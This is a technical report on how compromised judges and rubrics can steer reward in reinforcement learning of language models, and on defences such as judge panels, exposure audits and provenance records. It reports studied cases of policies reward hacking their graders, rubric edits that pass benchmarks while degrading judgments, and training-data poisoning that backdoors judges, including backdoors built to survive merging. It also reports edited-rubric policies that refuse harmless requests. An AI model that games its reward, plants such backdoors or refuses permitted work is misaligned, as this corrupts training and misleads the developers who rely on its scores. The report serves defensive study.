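# Grader designs that limit damage from a single compromised judge or rubric

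## How a rubric and a model judge produce a training reward

In reinforcement learning, one of the later stages of training a large language model, the model writes responses to prompts, a grader scores each response, and a training program adjusts the model to write more of what scored well. For arithmetic or code, the grader can be a short program that compares the answer with a known one or runs a test. Medical advice and research summaries can't be checked this way, so developers often have a second language model grade them using a written list of what a good response contains.

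The policy is the model being trained, and the judge is the model that grades its responses. A rubric is a list of criteria, each with a weight for how much it counts. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists readability as one advantage of rubrics. A person can look at a rubric and see why a response got its score, which isn't possible with only a number from a learned scoring model.

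This arrangement also makes training depend heavily on one judge and its rubric. In each of the small training runs on mathematics problems in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), one judge graded 76,800 responses, and its verdicts were the policy's only reward. If someone alters the judge or its rubric, the policy can learn whatever the altered part rewards. The designs in this report are meant to limit the influence of any single alteration.

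### From a prompt to a score

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical pipeline. GPT-4o and o3-mini used reference answers to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 prompts in medicine and science, and the researchers published both collections. During training, the policy, a small open model (Qwen2.5-7B), wrote 16 responses to each prompt. The judge, OpenAI's inexpensive gpt-4o-mini, checked each response against that prompt's rubric. Code turned the verdicts into one number per response, which the training program used to update the policy. On HealthBench, a test made up of clinical conversations and physicians' rubrics for them, the best variant scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than policies trained with a judge that rated responses from 1 to 10.

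The number is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here k is the number of criteria, each w is a criterion's weight, and each s is 1 if the judge marks the criterion met and 0 if not. R ranges from 0 to 1. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula but has the judge mark all the criteria in one call, whereas Gunjal and colleagues ask about each criterion separately. Some rubrics also list faults and give them negative weights. In the version used in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a response that avoids a fault earns the absolute value of its weight, and the divisor is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, so R stays between 0 and 1.

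Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single overall rating to use as the reward. This worked somewhat better than the explicit formula in their experiments, but the judge weighs the criteria internally, so nobody can check the arithmetic.

### From a score to an update

R alone does not tell the training program what to reinforce. A score of 0.5 is good on a prompt where the other attempts got 0.2, and poor where they got 0.9. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, compares each response with the others for the same prompt:

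A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

A is the group-relative advantage, calculated using the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Training makes a response more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of A determines how strong the effect is. GRPO is the most common algorithm in Shan and Shao's table of rubric-guided methods, and the Chinese company DeepSeek lists it among the training steps for its V4 models.

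For example, a model judge might grade four responses to the prompt "How should I treat a mild ankle sprain at home?" using a rubric whose weights add up to 10.

| Criterion | Weight | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says when to see a doctor | 4 | met | – | – | – |
| Advises rest and cold packs | 2 | met | met | met | – |
| Warns against an early return to sport | 2 | – | met | – | – |
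| Gives a likely recovery time | 1 | met | – | met | – |
| Uses plain language | 1 | met | met | met | met |
| **Score R** | | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Advantage A** | | +1.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −1.4 |

The mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so Response 1 gets (0.8 − 0.45) / 0.25 = 1.4. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact figures depend on how the program calculates the standard deviation. Dividing by three instead of four under the square root gives 0.29, and the outer advantages shrink to about 1.2. Programs also add a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero when all four scores are identical.

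Someone could replace the first criterion with "Recommends a certain brand of bandage" and keep its weight of 4. If only Response 4 names the brand, the scores become 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and the advantages become −1, +1, −1 and +1, even though the judge is unchanged and marks everything correctly. Training now pushes the policy away from the only response that said when to see a doctor, and towards one that offered plain language and a brand name. The scores differ by only 0.1, but dividing by their small standard deviation makes the advantages differ by 2.

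An altered judge can do similar damage even if the rubric is unchanged. If it marks Response 4 as meeting all five criteria, that response scores 1.0 and its advantage rises to about +1.4. Response 2's advantage falls from +0.2 to −0.7, although its own score has not changed.

A judge that adds the same bonus to every response in a group doesn't change the advantages, and Yang and colleagues prove that dividing every score by the same number doesn't either. A change in scores affects training only if it separates responses to the same prompt, and its effect is largest when few other responses score well. Lyu and colleagues calculated this effect for groups of eight responses that the judge either accepts or rejects. If q is the share accepted, an accepted response gets an advantage of √(7(1 − q) / 8q). Early in training, their vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses on hard prompts,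 which gave each accepted response an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy prompts they accepted 61% to 67%, for an advantage of 0.7 to 0.8. The policies in the main experiment learned to exploit flaws in the judge only on the hard prompts.

Some variants of GRPO subtract the mean but skip the division. *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates* (2026) uses one as a control and also cites a finding that the division can erase the size of a penalty. This happens in the bandage example, where two responses have one score and two have another. The advantages are −1 and +1 whether the gap is 0.1 or 0.8. Making a penalty heavier may therefore have less effect than a rubric's author expects.

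### Where one alteration reaches every score

*DeepSeekMath* notes that training methods "fully TRUST" the reward signal, even though carefully annotated data can contain around 20% errors. The training program uses whatever reward it receives, and several outside parties may have influenced that reward. In *MatrixReward* (2026), for example, the policy and the judge are both Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A DeepSeek model wrote the rubrics, the prompts came from an existing dataset, and the training code builds on an existing library.

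The most obvious way to interfere with the judge is to change its weights, the billions of numbers inside the model. Its developer can do this, as can an employee or intruder who can write to the stored file, or anyone who offers an altered copy for download. Someone who never touches the file can still influence the weights through training data. *BadJudge* (2025) studies hidden flaws that an attacker plants this way, and altering 1% of the judge's training data was enough to triple the score of a model the attacker chose. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) sorts that study's attackers by access. Some can only post text on the web, some also control the labels on the judge's training examples, and some control the finished weights.

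An employee who can edit a configuration file can switch to a different judge or version, perhaps with no bad intent. *QUEST* (2026) reports that when its developers replaced one judge with another on 45 open-ended tasks with three responses each, the ranking stayed the same on 28 tasks and changed on 17, mostly among responses with close scores. The developers found this reassuring, and it probably is for comparing finished systems. It is less reassuring for training with a group-relative advantage, where close scores can still produce large updates in opposite directions.

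Editing a rubric requires no access to any model. The rubric's author can do it, as can a vendor that sells training tasks with rubrics, an employee with editing rights, an intruder in the data store, or the publisher of a rubric collection that others download. Editing a criterion written for one prompt affects only that prompt, but Yang and colleagues note that many criteria are generic templates (such as "well-organized") that recur across prompts. A change to a template affects every prompt that uses it. Al Masoud and colleagues describe rubric edits that steered a judge on chosen subjects while its results on standard validation sets stayed good.

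Code then combines the scores. It looks up the weights, handles verdicts it cannot parse, gives faults a negative sign and, if there are several judges, merges their scores. One wrong sign can turn a penalty into a reward. The training team's engineers, the maintainers of any library the code uses, and an intruder with access to the repository can all change it. Inspecting the judge and the rubric would not reveal such a change.

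The last component is the service through which the training program calls the judge. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) used both common arrangements, calling DeepSeek's models through the company's own service and running the other models locally. With a remote service, the vendor or one of its employees can change the model without changing its name, or alter the instructions wrapped around each request. An intruder who intercepts the connection can change the replies. The customer sees only the verdicts. Running the judge locally prevents the vendor from changing it after the download, but the customer's own staff could still tamper with it, and whoever published the file could have done so beforehand. Access to the grading pipeline is useful to an attacker. Al Masoud and colleagues cite experiments in which attacks on the pipeline succeeded 15 percentage points more often, on average, than attacks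 hidden in the text under evaluation.

### Reward hacking and deliberate compromise

A policy can learn to score well without doing the task well, even if nobody has tampered with anything. This is called reward hacking. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives an example from a related setting, in which a program repeatedly rewrote a prompt to raise a judge's score. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords. Without breaking any rule, the program ended up wrapping every explanation in stock phrases that were full of these keywords but added nothing.

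Mahmoud and colleagues separate two sources of reward hacking. The judge may mark a criterion as met when stronger judges disagree, or it may apply the rubric well enough while the rubric omits something that matters, such as conciseness. Someone can also deliberately compromise either the judge or the rubric. They can alter the judge's weights, version or outputs to favour responses of their choosing, or they can write or edit the rubric to favour those responses, in which case the judge still works as it should.

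Most of the available experiments study reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a compromised judge. It treats a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, then adds a deliberate bias. A second judge looked for a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and added 0.5 to the reward whenever it found that feature. The researchers tried four features on two datasets, and the policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. The policy that learned self-praise in the medical setting scored 36.1 on HealthBench, against 47.4 for one trained without the bonus. In the other two settings, the researchers suspect that the policy produced the feature too rarely to discover the bonus.

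Lyu and colleagues have better evidence on that point. For each pattern, they multiplied how often the policy produced it by how often the judge wrongly accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the policy exploited a flaw, the pattern with the highest product was the first to increase rapidly. The pattern the judge wrongly accepted most often came first in only 6 of those runs. Before the researchers planted these patterns in the policy's earlier training data, only 19 of 174,760 responses contained any of them. Policies trained without planted patterns never exploited the judge.

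Training can reinforce a behaviour only after the policy produces it, and a reward has a larger effect on the policy when few other responses receive it. Both points should also hold for a deliberate attack, because the update rule is the same whoever caused the flaw in the grader.

The rates at which policies find accidental flaws do not carry over to flaws planted by an attacker. An accidental flaw may involve something the policy almost never writes, while an attacker can choose something it writes often, or also tamper with its earlier training data. Cases where a policy failed to find an accidental flaw are therefore little reassurance that it would miss a planted one.

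In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, a weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as a strong one, but the two made each kind of mistake in nearly the same proportions. A flaw that someone plants in one judge, however, need not appear in any other, so it should be easier to expose by comparing judges, unless the attacker has altered the rubric they all share.

The evidence is thinnest on detection. Reward hacking usually builds up as the policy adapts, and nobody is trying to hide it. An attacker can choose a behaviour that looks harmless, confine it to a few subjects, or make the change halfway through a run. A check that catches reward hacking may well miss an attacker who knows about the check. Ordinary judge error also makes an attack somewhat harder to notice. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports a judge that, with no attacker involved, matched human labels 80% of the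 time on the small sample used to tune it and 51.9% on the full set.

### Five protections

In a judge panel, several models, preferably from different developers, score the same response. The scores can set the reward, as in *Judging the Judges* (2026), or only measure the policy, as in the work of Mahmoud and colleagues. Rotating rubrics change which criteria count during training, while held-out rubrics are used only to measure the policy. In a human spot check, a person regrades a sample of what the judge has graded. A provenance record is a tamper-evident log of who wrote, changed and approved each rubric and which training steps used it. Separation of duties means that no single person or organisation controls both the writing of rubrics and the running of judges.

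## Altered rubrics and backdoored judges: what standard checks recovered

An altered judge or rubric does little harm if an ordinary check catches it before training. The usual check measures how often the judge agrees with human labels on a benchmark, a fixed set of examples. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) edited rubrics to pass this check, then tried three more checks. *BadJudge* tests a different set of defences on judges with a planted flaw.

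### Rubrics that still pass the benchmark

The judge in Ding and colleagues' experiments reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Its rubric is a set of written instructions with no numerical weights. The attacker can reword the rubric and try it out on sample pairs of responses, but can't change the responses or access the judge's model weights.

Each experiment pairs a benchmark, where the training team can check the judge, with a target task, where the team uses the judge unchecked. An automated search reworded the rubric so that the judge disagreed with people more often on the target task while its benchmark accuracy held steady. The table shows the results for the main judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, on 1,000 fresh examples of each kind. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the response people preferred, so guessing scores about 50%. The last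 two columns show how many points two other judges lost on the target task with the same edited rubrics.

| Target task | Benchmark accuracy, original → edited | Target accuracy, original → edited | Gemma-3-27B, points lost | DeepSeek-V3, points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, real-world questions | 72.8 → 73.2 | 61.9 → 52.4 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Helpfulness, creative writing | 72.8 → 72.1 | 59.1 → 54.5 | 2.1 | 4.9 |
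| Harmlessness, RMB dataset | 68.6 → 70.6 | 82.6 → 54.7 | 21.7 | 18.8 |
| Harmlessness, PKU-SafeRLHF dataset | 67.4 → 69.1 | 69.8 → 62.7 | 3.2 | 3.9 |

On the RMB dataset, the judge lost 27.9 points and did only slightly better than chance, while its benchmark accuracy rose by 2 points. A team that looked only at the benchmark would have thought the new rubric was an improvement.

Switching judges would not have solved the problem, since the other two lost accuracy on every target task. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the rewordings during the search, which might make it unusually susceptible to them, but Google's Gemma did not. The researchers also repeated the search with a smaller Gemma model as the main judge and tested the resulting rubrics on three judges. They call the second search's harmlessness results mixed because the gap between benchmark and target accuracy sometimes shrank, but target accuracy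 fell in all 12 combinations of judge and task, by 1.1 to 21.0 points.

Rubric tuning can cause some of the damage without an attacker. As a control, the researchers tuned rubrics for benchmark accuracy alone and ignored the target task. On three of the four tasks, scores fell by at most 1.5 points or rose. On PKU-SafeRLHF, they fell by 4.7 points, about two thirds of the drop from the deliberate attack. A team that sees such a drop can't tell from its size whether someone caused it on purpose.

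Reading the rubric may not help much either. In blind comparisons, DeepSeek-V3, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini and human raters all tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals. This evidence is limited, since each made only 30 comparisons per setting and DeepSeek-V3 was rating its own rewordings. The published excerpts also look reasonable, and many honest rubric authors would write the same thing. One edited helpfulness rubric favours responses that get straight to the point, and one for harmlessness favours the response that engages least with a harmful premise.

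### From altered labels to a worse policy

Ding and colleagues then checked whether the damage carried over to trained models. Qwen3-14B labelled 20,000 pairs of responses from each domain, once under the original rubric and once under the edited one. The researchers trained separate policies on the two sets of labels using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses and needs no judge during training. DeepSeek-V3 compared the policies' answers to new prompts.

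The policy trained on target-task labels from the edited rubric won 40.2% of comparisons on real-world questions and 41.7% on PKU-SafeRLHF, where 50% would mean no difference. In the other combinations of training data and test prompts, win rates ranged from 23.9% to 43.1%. Some of these policies gave one-word answers where a short explanation would have been better, or refused harmless requests. The win rate on target tasks was also around 40% under two separate reward models, which score responses without a written rubric, so the result doesn't depend on DeepSeek-V3 alone.

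The lowest figure, 23.9%, came from benchmark prompts, the kind used in the check that the edited rubric had passed. The benchmark measures agreement on a fixed set of pairs, but training uses the judge's verdicts on many other pairs, which can change without affecting the benchmark score.

Nobody has repeated this experiment with GRPO. The effect could well be larger there, because a GRPO policy keeps generating new responses and can move further towards whatever the rubric favours, while a DPO policy learns only from a fixed set of pairs.

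### Why three more checks fell short

The researchers next tried to recover the lost accuracy by showing the judge a few correctly judged examples, taking a majority vote of three judges, or requiring the edited rubric to pass a second benchmark. The table shows how many points target accuracy still fell below that of Qwen3-14B under the original rubric.

| Target task | No extra check | Worked examples | Vote of three judges | Second benchmark |
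|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, real-world questions | 9.5 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Helpfulness, creative writing | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Harmlessness, RMB | 27.9 | 25.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 |
| Harmlessness, PKU-SafeRLHF | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

The worked examples barely helped Qwen3-14B, even though the table gives the better of two attempts, one with two examples and one with four. None of the examples came from the target task, and the altered instructions stayed in the prompt. Gemma's results were inconsistent. Four examples raised its accuracy on RMB from 60.5% to 67.8%, but two examples lowered it on real-world questions from 58.3% to 51.2%.

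The vote recovered between 0.1 and 3.7 points. Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-27B and DeepSeek-V3 each graded the pairs independently, but all three read the same altered rubric, so they tended to make the same mistakes. Judges can also err together when the rubric is sound. On three of the four tasks, Gemma alone was more accurate than the panel. This is a fair test of a panel against a compromised rubric, but it doesn't test a panel with one compromised judge, where the other members would still be grading properly.

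The second benchmark did best on three tasks but recovered nothing on RMB, where the same altered rubric passed both benchmarks and the judge's accuracy on the second one rose from 86.9% to 89.2%. A benchmark can only reveal changes on the kinds of prompts it contains. These figures probably also overstate how well the defence works, because the researchers picked from rubrics they had already generated, whereas an attacker who knew about the second benchmark could have searched for edits that passed both.

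Ding and colleagues recommend testing across more domains and auditing individual cases. One easy audit would be to run the judge under the old and new rubrics on the actual training prompts and have someone read the pairs where the verdict changes. This needs no labels in advance. On RMB, a fall from 82.6% to 54.7% means that at least 27.9% of the verdicts changed, which would be hard to overlook. Changes in creative writing would be harder to spot, because only 4.6% of the verdicts are guaranteed to have changed. The comparison is useless if the rubric was malicious from its first draft, because there is no honest version to compare it with.

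### Judges with a planted flaw

In *BadJudge*, the attacker creates a backdoor in the judge by corrupting its training data. The judge then gives top marks to any response containing a chosen feature, called the trigger, and grades other responses more or less as before.

The judges were small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Mistral-7B, Qwen1.5-7B and Llama-3-8B), trained to give scores from 1 to 5. The damage depended heavily on the attacker's access. The table shows results for the Mistral judge when 10% of its training data was altered and the trigger was a rare word, the simplest of the three trigger types.

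| What the attacker controls | Who might have this access | Mean score, before → after | Responses given top marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text of some training examples | Someone whose web posts end up in the training data | 1.3 → 2.3 | 1% |
| The text and the grades | A dishonest annotator | 1.4 → 3.0 | 25% |
| The text, the grades and the choice of examples to alter | Someone who publishes altered weights, or an insider | 1.5 → 4.9 | 94% |

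At the lowest level of access, the two less conspicuous types of trigger didn't help the attacker. At the middle level, the writing-style trigger earned top marks 85% of the time, far more often than the rare-word trigger. The finding that altering 1% of the data can triple a score comes from the highest level. The main text reports a rise from 1.4 to 4.6, but an appendix table for what appears to be the same experiment gives 2.0 to 4.5, which is closer to double. Each score is an average over only 80 prompts, so small differences mean little.

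Ordinary validation could easily miss the flaw. On responses without the trigger, the Mistral judge matched GPT-4o-mini's score 42.5% of the time before the strongest attack and 45.0% after it. The writing-style trigger would have been easier to notice at the middle level of access, where agreement fell to 23.8%. Three automatic detectors didn't help. The most sensitive flagged 79% to 94% of responses with a trigger, but also more than 80% of those without one.

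The trigger also works in the rubric. When it was placed there, the judge gave top marks 67.5% of the time. So someone who writes rubrics and knows about the backdoor could activate it without modifying the judge.

### Merging as a defence

*BadJudge* also compares three ways to repair the judge. At the highest level of access, adding five worked examples to the prompt only reduced the rate of top marks from 94% to 75%. Further training on clean data reduced it to 6%, and merging reduced it to zero. Merging means averaging the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same base model. The average keeps only half of the change from each model's fine-tuning, which seems to dilute the backdoor. Merging worked even though both models had been poisoned, and the merged judge agreed with GPT-4o-mini slightly more often than the judge did before merging.

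That result holds for judges that score one response at a time. For judges that choose between two responses, merging reduced the attack's success from 95.0% to 58.8% at the highest level of access. At the lowest level, success rose from 31.2% to 46.2%. These figures are in an appendix, and the abstract includes only the reduction to near zero.

*Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper, gives more reason for caution. It tested merging on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B. In the Llama results, an ordinary backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to zero, much as in *BadJudge*. A backdoor designed to survive merging still worked 92% to 100% of the time under four merging methods, with little effect on the model's normal accuracy.

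Merging models can also spread or create backdoors. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) reports that merging spread backdoors to tasks the attacker hadn't targeted, where average attack success rose from 55.6% to 69.6% for one attack and from 40.0% to 59.0% for another. The paper also proposes a defence that reduces the effect. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which several models that each seemed harmless produced a backdoored model when merged. A team that merges judges should therefore test the merged model as well as the individual judges.

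None of these later experiments used judges, so the exact rates may not carry over. But they suggest that merging works best against an attacker who didn't expect it. Merging also requires access to the weights and a second model with the same base, so a team can't use it on a judge it can only reach through a vendor's service.

### When a judge's flaw reaches the policy

*BadJudge* measures only the backdoor's effect on the judge's scores. Its attacker trained a model to include the trigger in every response, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning has to discover the trigger on its own, which is why many flaws are never exploited.

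Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of faulty graders and conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning down. They describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which flipping the rewards on 40% of questions reduced a model's final score on a mathematics test only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Errors that the policy can trigger do far more damage. When Egashira and colleagues rewarded wrong answers that contained a certain word, accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it.

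Lyu and colleagues turn this into a prediction that a team can make before training. They call their measure exposure:

exposure = N × p × f

Exposure is the expected number of wrongly rewarded responses per training step. It equals N × p × f, where N is the number of responses the policy writes per step, p is the share that show a given pattern, and f is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of responses and is wrongly accepted 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. A pattern that appears in 1% and is wrongly accepted 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3, so the policy should exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge is better at rejecting it.

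Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first in the 12 main runs with exploitation and in six later runs designed to set the two factors against each other. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited. That threshold also correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in 8 of 9 runs with judges set aside for testing.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to which patterns would be exploited. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation of exploited from unexploited patterns and 0.5 is chance, exposure scored 0.974, the judge's false acceptance rate alone scored 0.937, and its overall accuracy scored 0.379. That last score is below chance, meaning the more accurate judges in this small group tended to be exploited more. One judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the less accurate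 model it was built from (93.3%) was exploited in one.

### Exposure as an audit before training

To use this as an audit, a team lists patterns that might fool the judge, tests each on problems with known answers, and samples the starting policy to see how often it produces them. Lyu and colleagues used 14 patterns, 471 problems and 4,000 policy responses, about 5% as many responses as in one training run. The team can then fix the flaw with the highest exposure or choose another judge.

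The audit takes few resources but needs repeating. When the researchers blocked the first pattern a policy had exploited, exploitation of another began only 10 or 20 steps later than in the original run. In three of four other runs, a second pattern had replaced the first by step 300. The second pattern's exposure before training had been between 0.89 and 1.46, which would have looked safe. As the first pattern spreads to most of the responses, it loses its advantage over the rest of the group, and a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can overtake it.

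All of this evidence comes from one small policy (1.5 billion parameters) trained on mathematics problems with planted patterns. Without planting, exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted everything. Natural flaws can still do damage, however. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run that collapsed without any planted patterns. The policy learned to write only openers such as "Thought process:", and the much larger judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept rewarding them. According to Gupta and Joshi, these responses eventually made up 94% of the policy's outputs.

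An attacker can also raise p in advance. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) planted a habit of calling an outside tool controlled by the attacker. Before reinforcement learning, the attack succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. Afterwards it succeeded 40% to 98% of the time on prompts like those used in training, although nobody altered the reward or training data at that stage. The tool gave correct answers, so using it earned more reward than the policy's own attempts. In Lyu and colleagues' setup, a pattern in 0.2% of responses would have an exposure of at most 0.5, well below their threshold, so a threshold from one training setup is not a safe limit for another.

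A more basic weakness of the audit against deliberate attacks is that it only tests patterns on the list, and a team is unlikely to list an attacker's deliberately obscure trigger. But the policy rarely writes an obscure trigger, so the attacker would probably need access to the policy's earlier training data as well as to the judge.

Altered rubrics are more worrying in this respect because the edits in Ding and colleagues' excerpts favour short answers and refusals, which most policies already produce. Exposure would be high from the first step, and the attacker would not need to tamper with the policy's earlier training data. The audit would also miss the problem if it used the altered rubric to decide which acceptances were wrong, because the judge would be applying that rubric correctly.

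A team could adapt the audit by dropping the list and grading the same 4,000 responses from the starting policy twice, once with the judge and rubric it plans to use and once with a pair it trusts. It would then look for what the responses that the planned pair favours more than the trusted pair have in common. Nobody has tested this against a deliberate attack. It should work better for a changed preference, such as favouring short answers, than for a trigger that appears in only one or two of the 4,000 responses.

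## Nine judges from seven model families

The idea behind a judge panel is that when one judge makes a mistake, the others will usually outvote it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this on nine language models from seven families: two models each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek.

### Counting independent judges

The main test used 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, a judge had to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled every pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with their most common answer. Individual judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs.

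Kohli then calculated how strongly the errors of every two judges were correlated. A correlation of 1 means that two judges are wrong on exactly the same items, and 0 means that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other any more likely. The average was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics turns this average into the effective number of judges, which is how many fully independent judges would carry as much information as the panel:

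n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

Here k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between their errors. With c at 0.391, three judges are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.391) = 1.68 independent ones, and nine are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Kohli also measured the effective number for every smaller panel the nine judges could form, and the averages closely match the formula.

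| Judges in the panel | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | No limit (formula) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number | 1.45 | 1.69 | 1.96 | 2.09 | 2.18 | 2.56 |

Going from five judges to nine adds the equivalent of only 0.22 of an independent judge. At the same average correlation, no number of judges would be equivalent to more than 1 / 0.391, or 2.56, independent judges.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, just two items more than the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, at 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges kept their individual error rates but made their mistakes independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. Some items are harder for every judge, but Kohli estimates that this explains at most 14% of the shortfall.

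Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they look. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them, an accuracy of 90.9%. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% of these verdicts would have been wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends treating a unanimous verdict from three judges as high-confidence. That is reasonable for ranking verdicts by confidence, since accuracy fell to 63.1% on items where any judge disagreed. It is riskier in training, because a policy can learn to write more of the responses that every judge gets wrong.

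The effective number was similar on two related datasets and on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses. It ranged from 1.99 to 2.48, and the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. People also share errors, especially on ambiguous items, but less than the judges do. Kohli estimates that ten human labels per item are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones.

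### Why different families make the same mistakes

Judges from the same family shared only slightly more errors than judges from different families, with average correlations of about 0.44 and 0.39. The three most similar pairs all came from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the seven remaining judges were worth 1.93, less than the average panel of seven.

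*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) created ten judges by giving five small open models two prompt styles each. On 1,133 pairs of responses from RewardBench, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.206, so the ten judges were worth only 3.51 independent ones. The researchers had predicted that judges from the same family would share more errors, but the correlation was 0.078 lower within families than between them. On another dataset, it was 0.19 higher within families. This is a weak test of whether family matters, because each family contained only one model with two prompts. It does show that using models from five different developers was not enough to make the errors independent.

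Capability seems to matter more. Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three models from different companies that each judged 91% to 93% of RewardBench pairs correctly. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making the three equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. When one was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, 7.7 times its usual rate. Wrong reference labels in the benchmark may explain some of this correlation. Every judge that answers a mislabeled pair correctly is counted as making the same mistake, and a few such labels matter a lot when judges make so few errors.

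The average correlation between a leading model and a small open one was much lower, at 0.07. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83. The larger panel was still slightly less accurate than the three leading models from different companies, at 91.5% against 93.3%, so a higher effective number doesn't guarantee better verdicts.

Newer models have not changed this result much. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models from ten providers on the same kinds of sentence tasks that Kohli used. Counting errors as Kohli did, they found that the 32 models were worth 1.97 to 2.23 judges. Measures that compare the panel with the full spread of human answers gave between 2.3 and 6.5. The effective number therefore depends on the task and on what counts as an error, so a team should measure it on its own prompts.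 This is practical because Kohli found that the estimate settles after 200 to 300 labelled items.

Classifying sentences is simpler than grading with a rubric, and a study by Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, is closer to the training setup. They gave the same criteria to three language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and to Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. They then took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets with graded criteria. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent.

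Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the criteria may be part of the cause. Human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, in which case every judge read the same incomplete instructions. The researchers call this explanation exploratory. If it is right, a clearer rubric would help more than another judge.

### When a panel beats a single judge

The case for panels goes back to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), which compared a panel of three small models from different families (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) with GPT-4, then a common choice of judge. The panel cost about a seventh as much and agreed better with people on three sets of factual questions. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement.

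| Question set | GPT-4 | Average panel member | Best panel member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.885 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.840 | 0.873 | 0.867 |

Part of GPT-4's deficit came from its prompt. Telling it not to overthink raised its score on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel also reduced favouritism. As a judge, GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second among chatbots, while human voters had placed it fourth. The panel's ranking was closer to the voters' overall.

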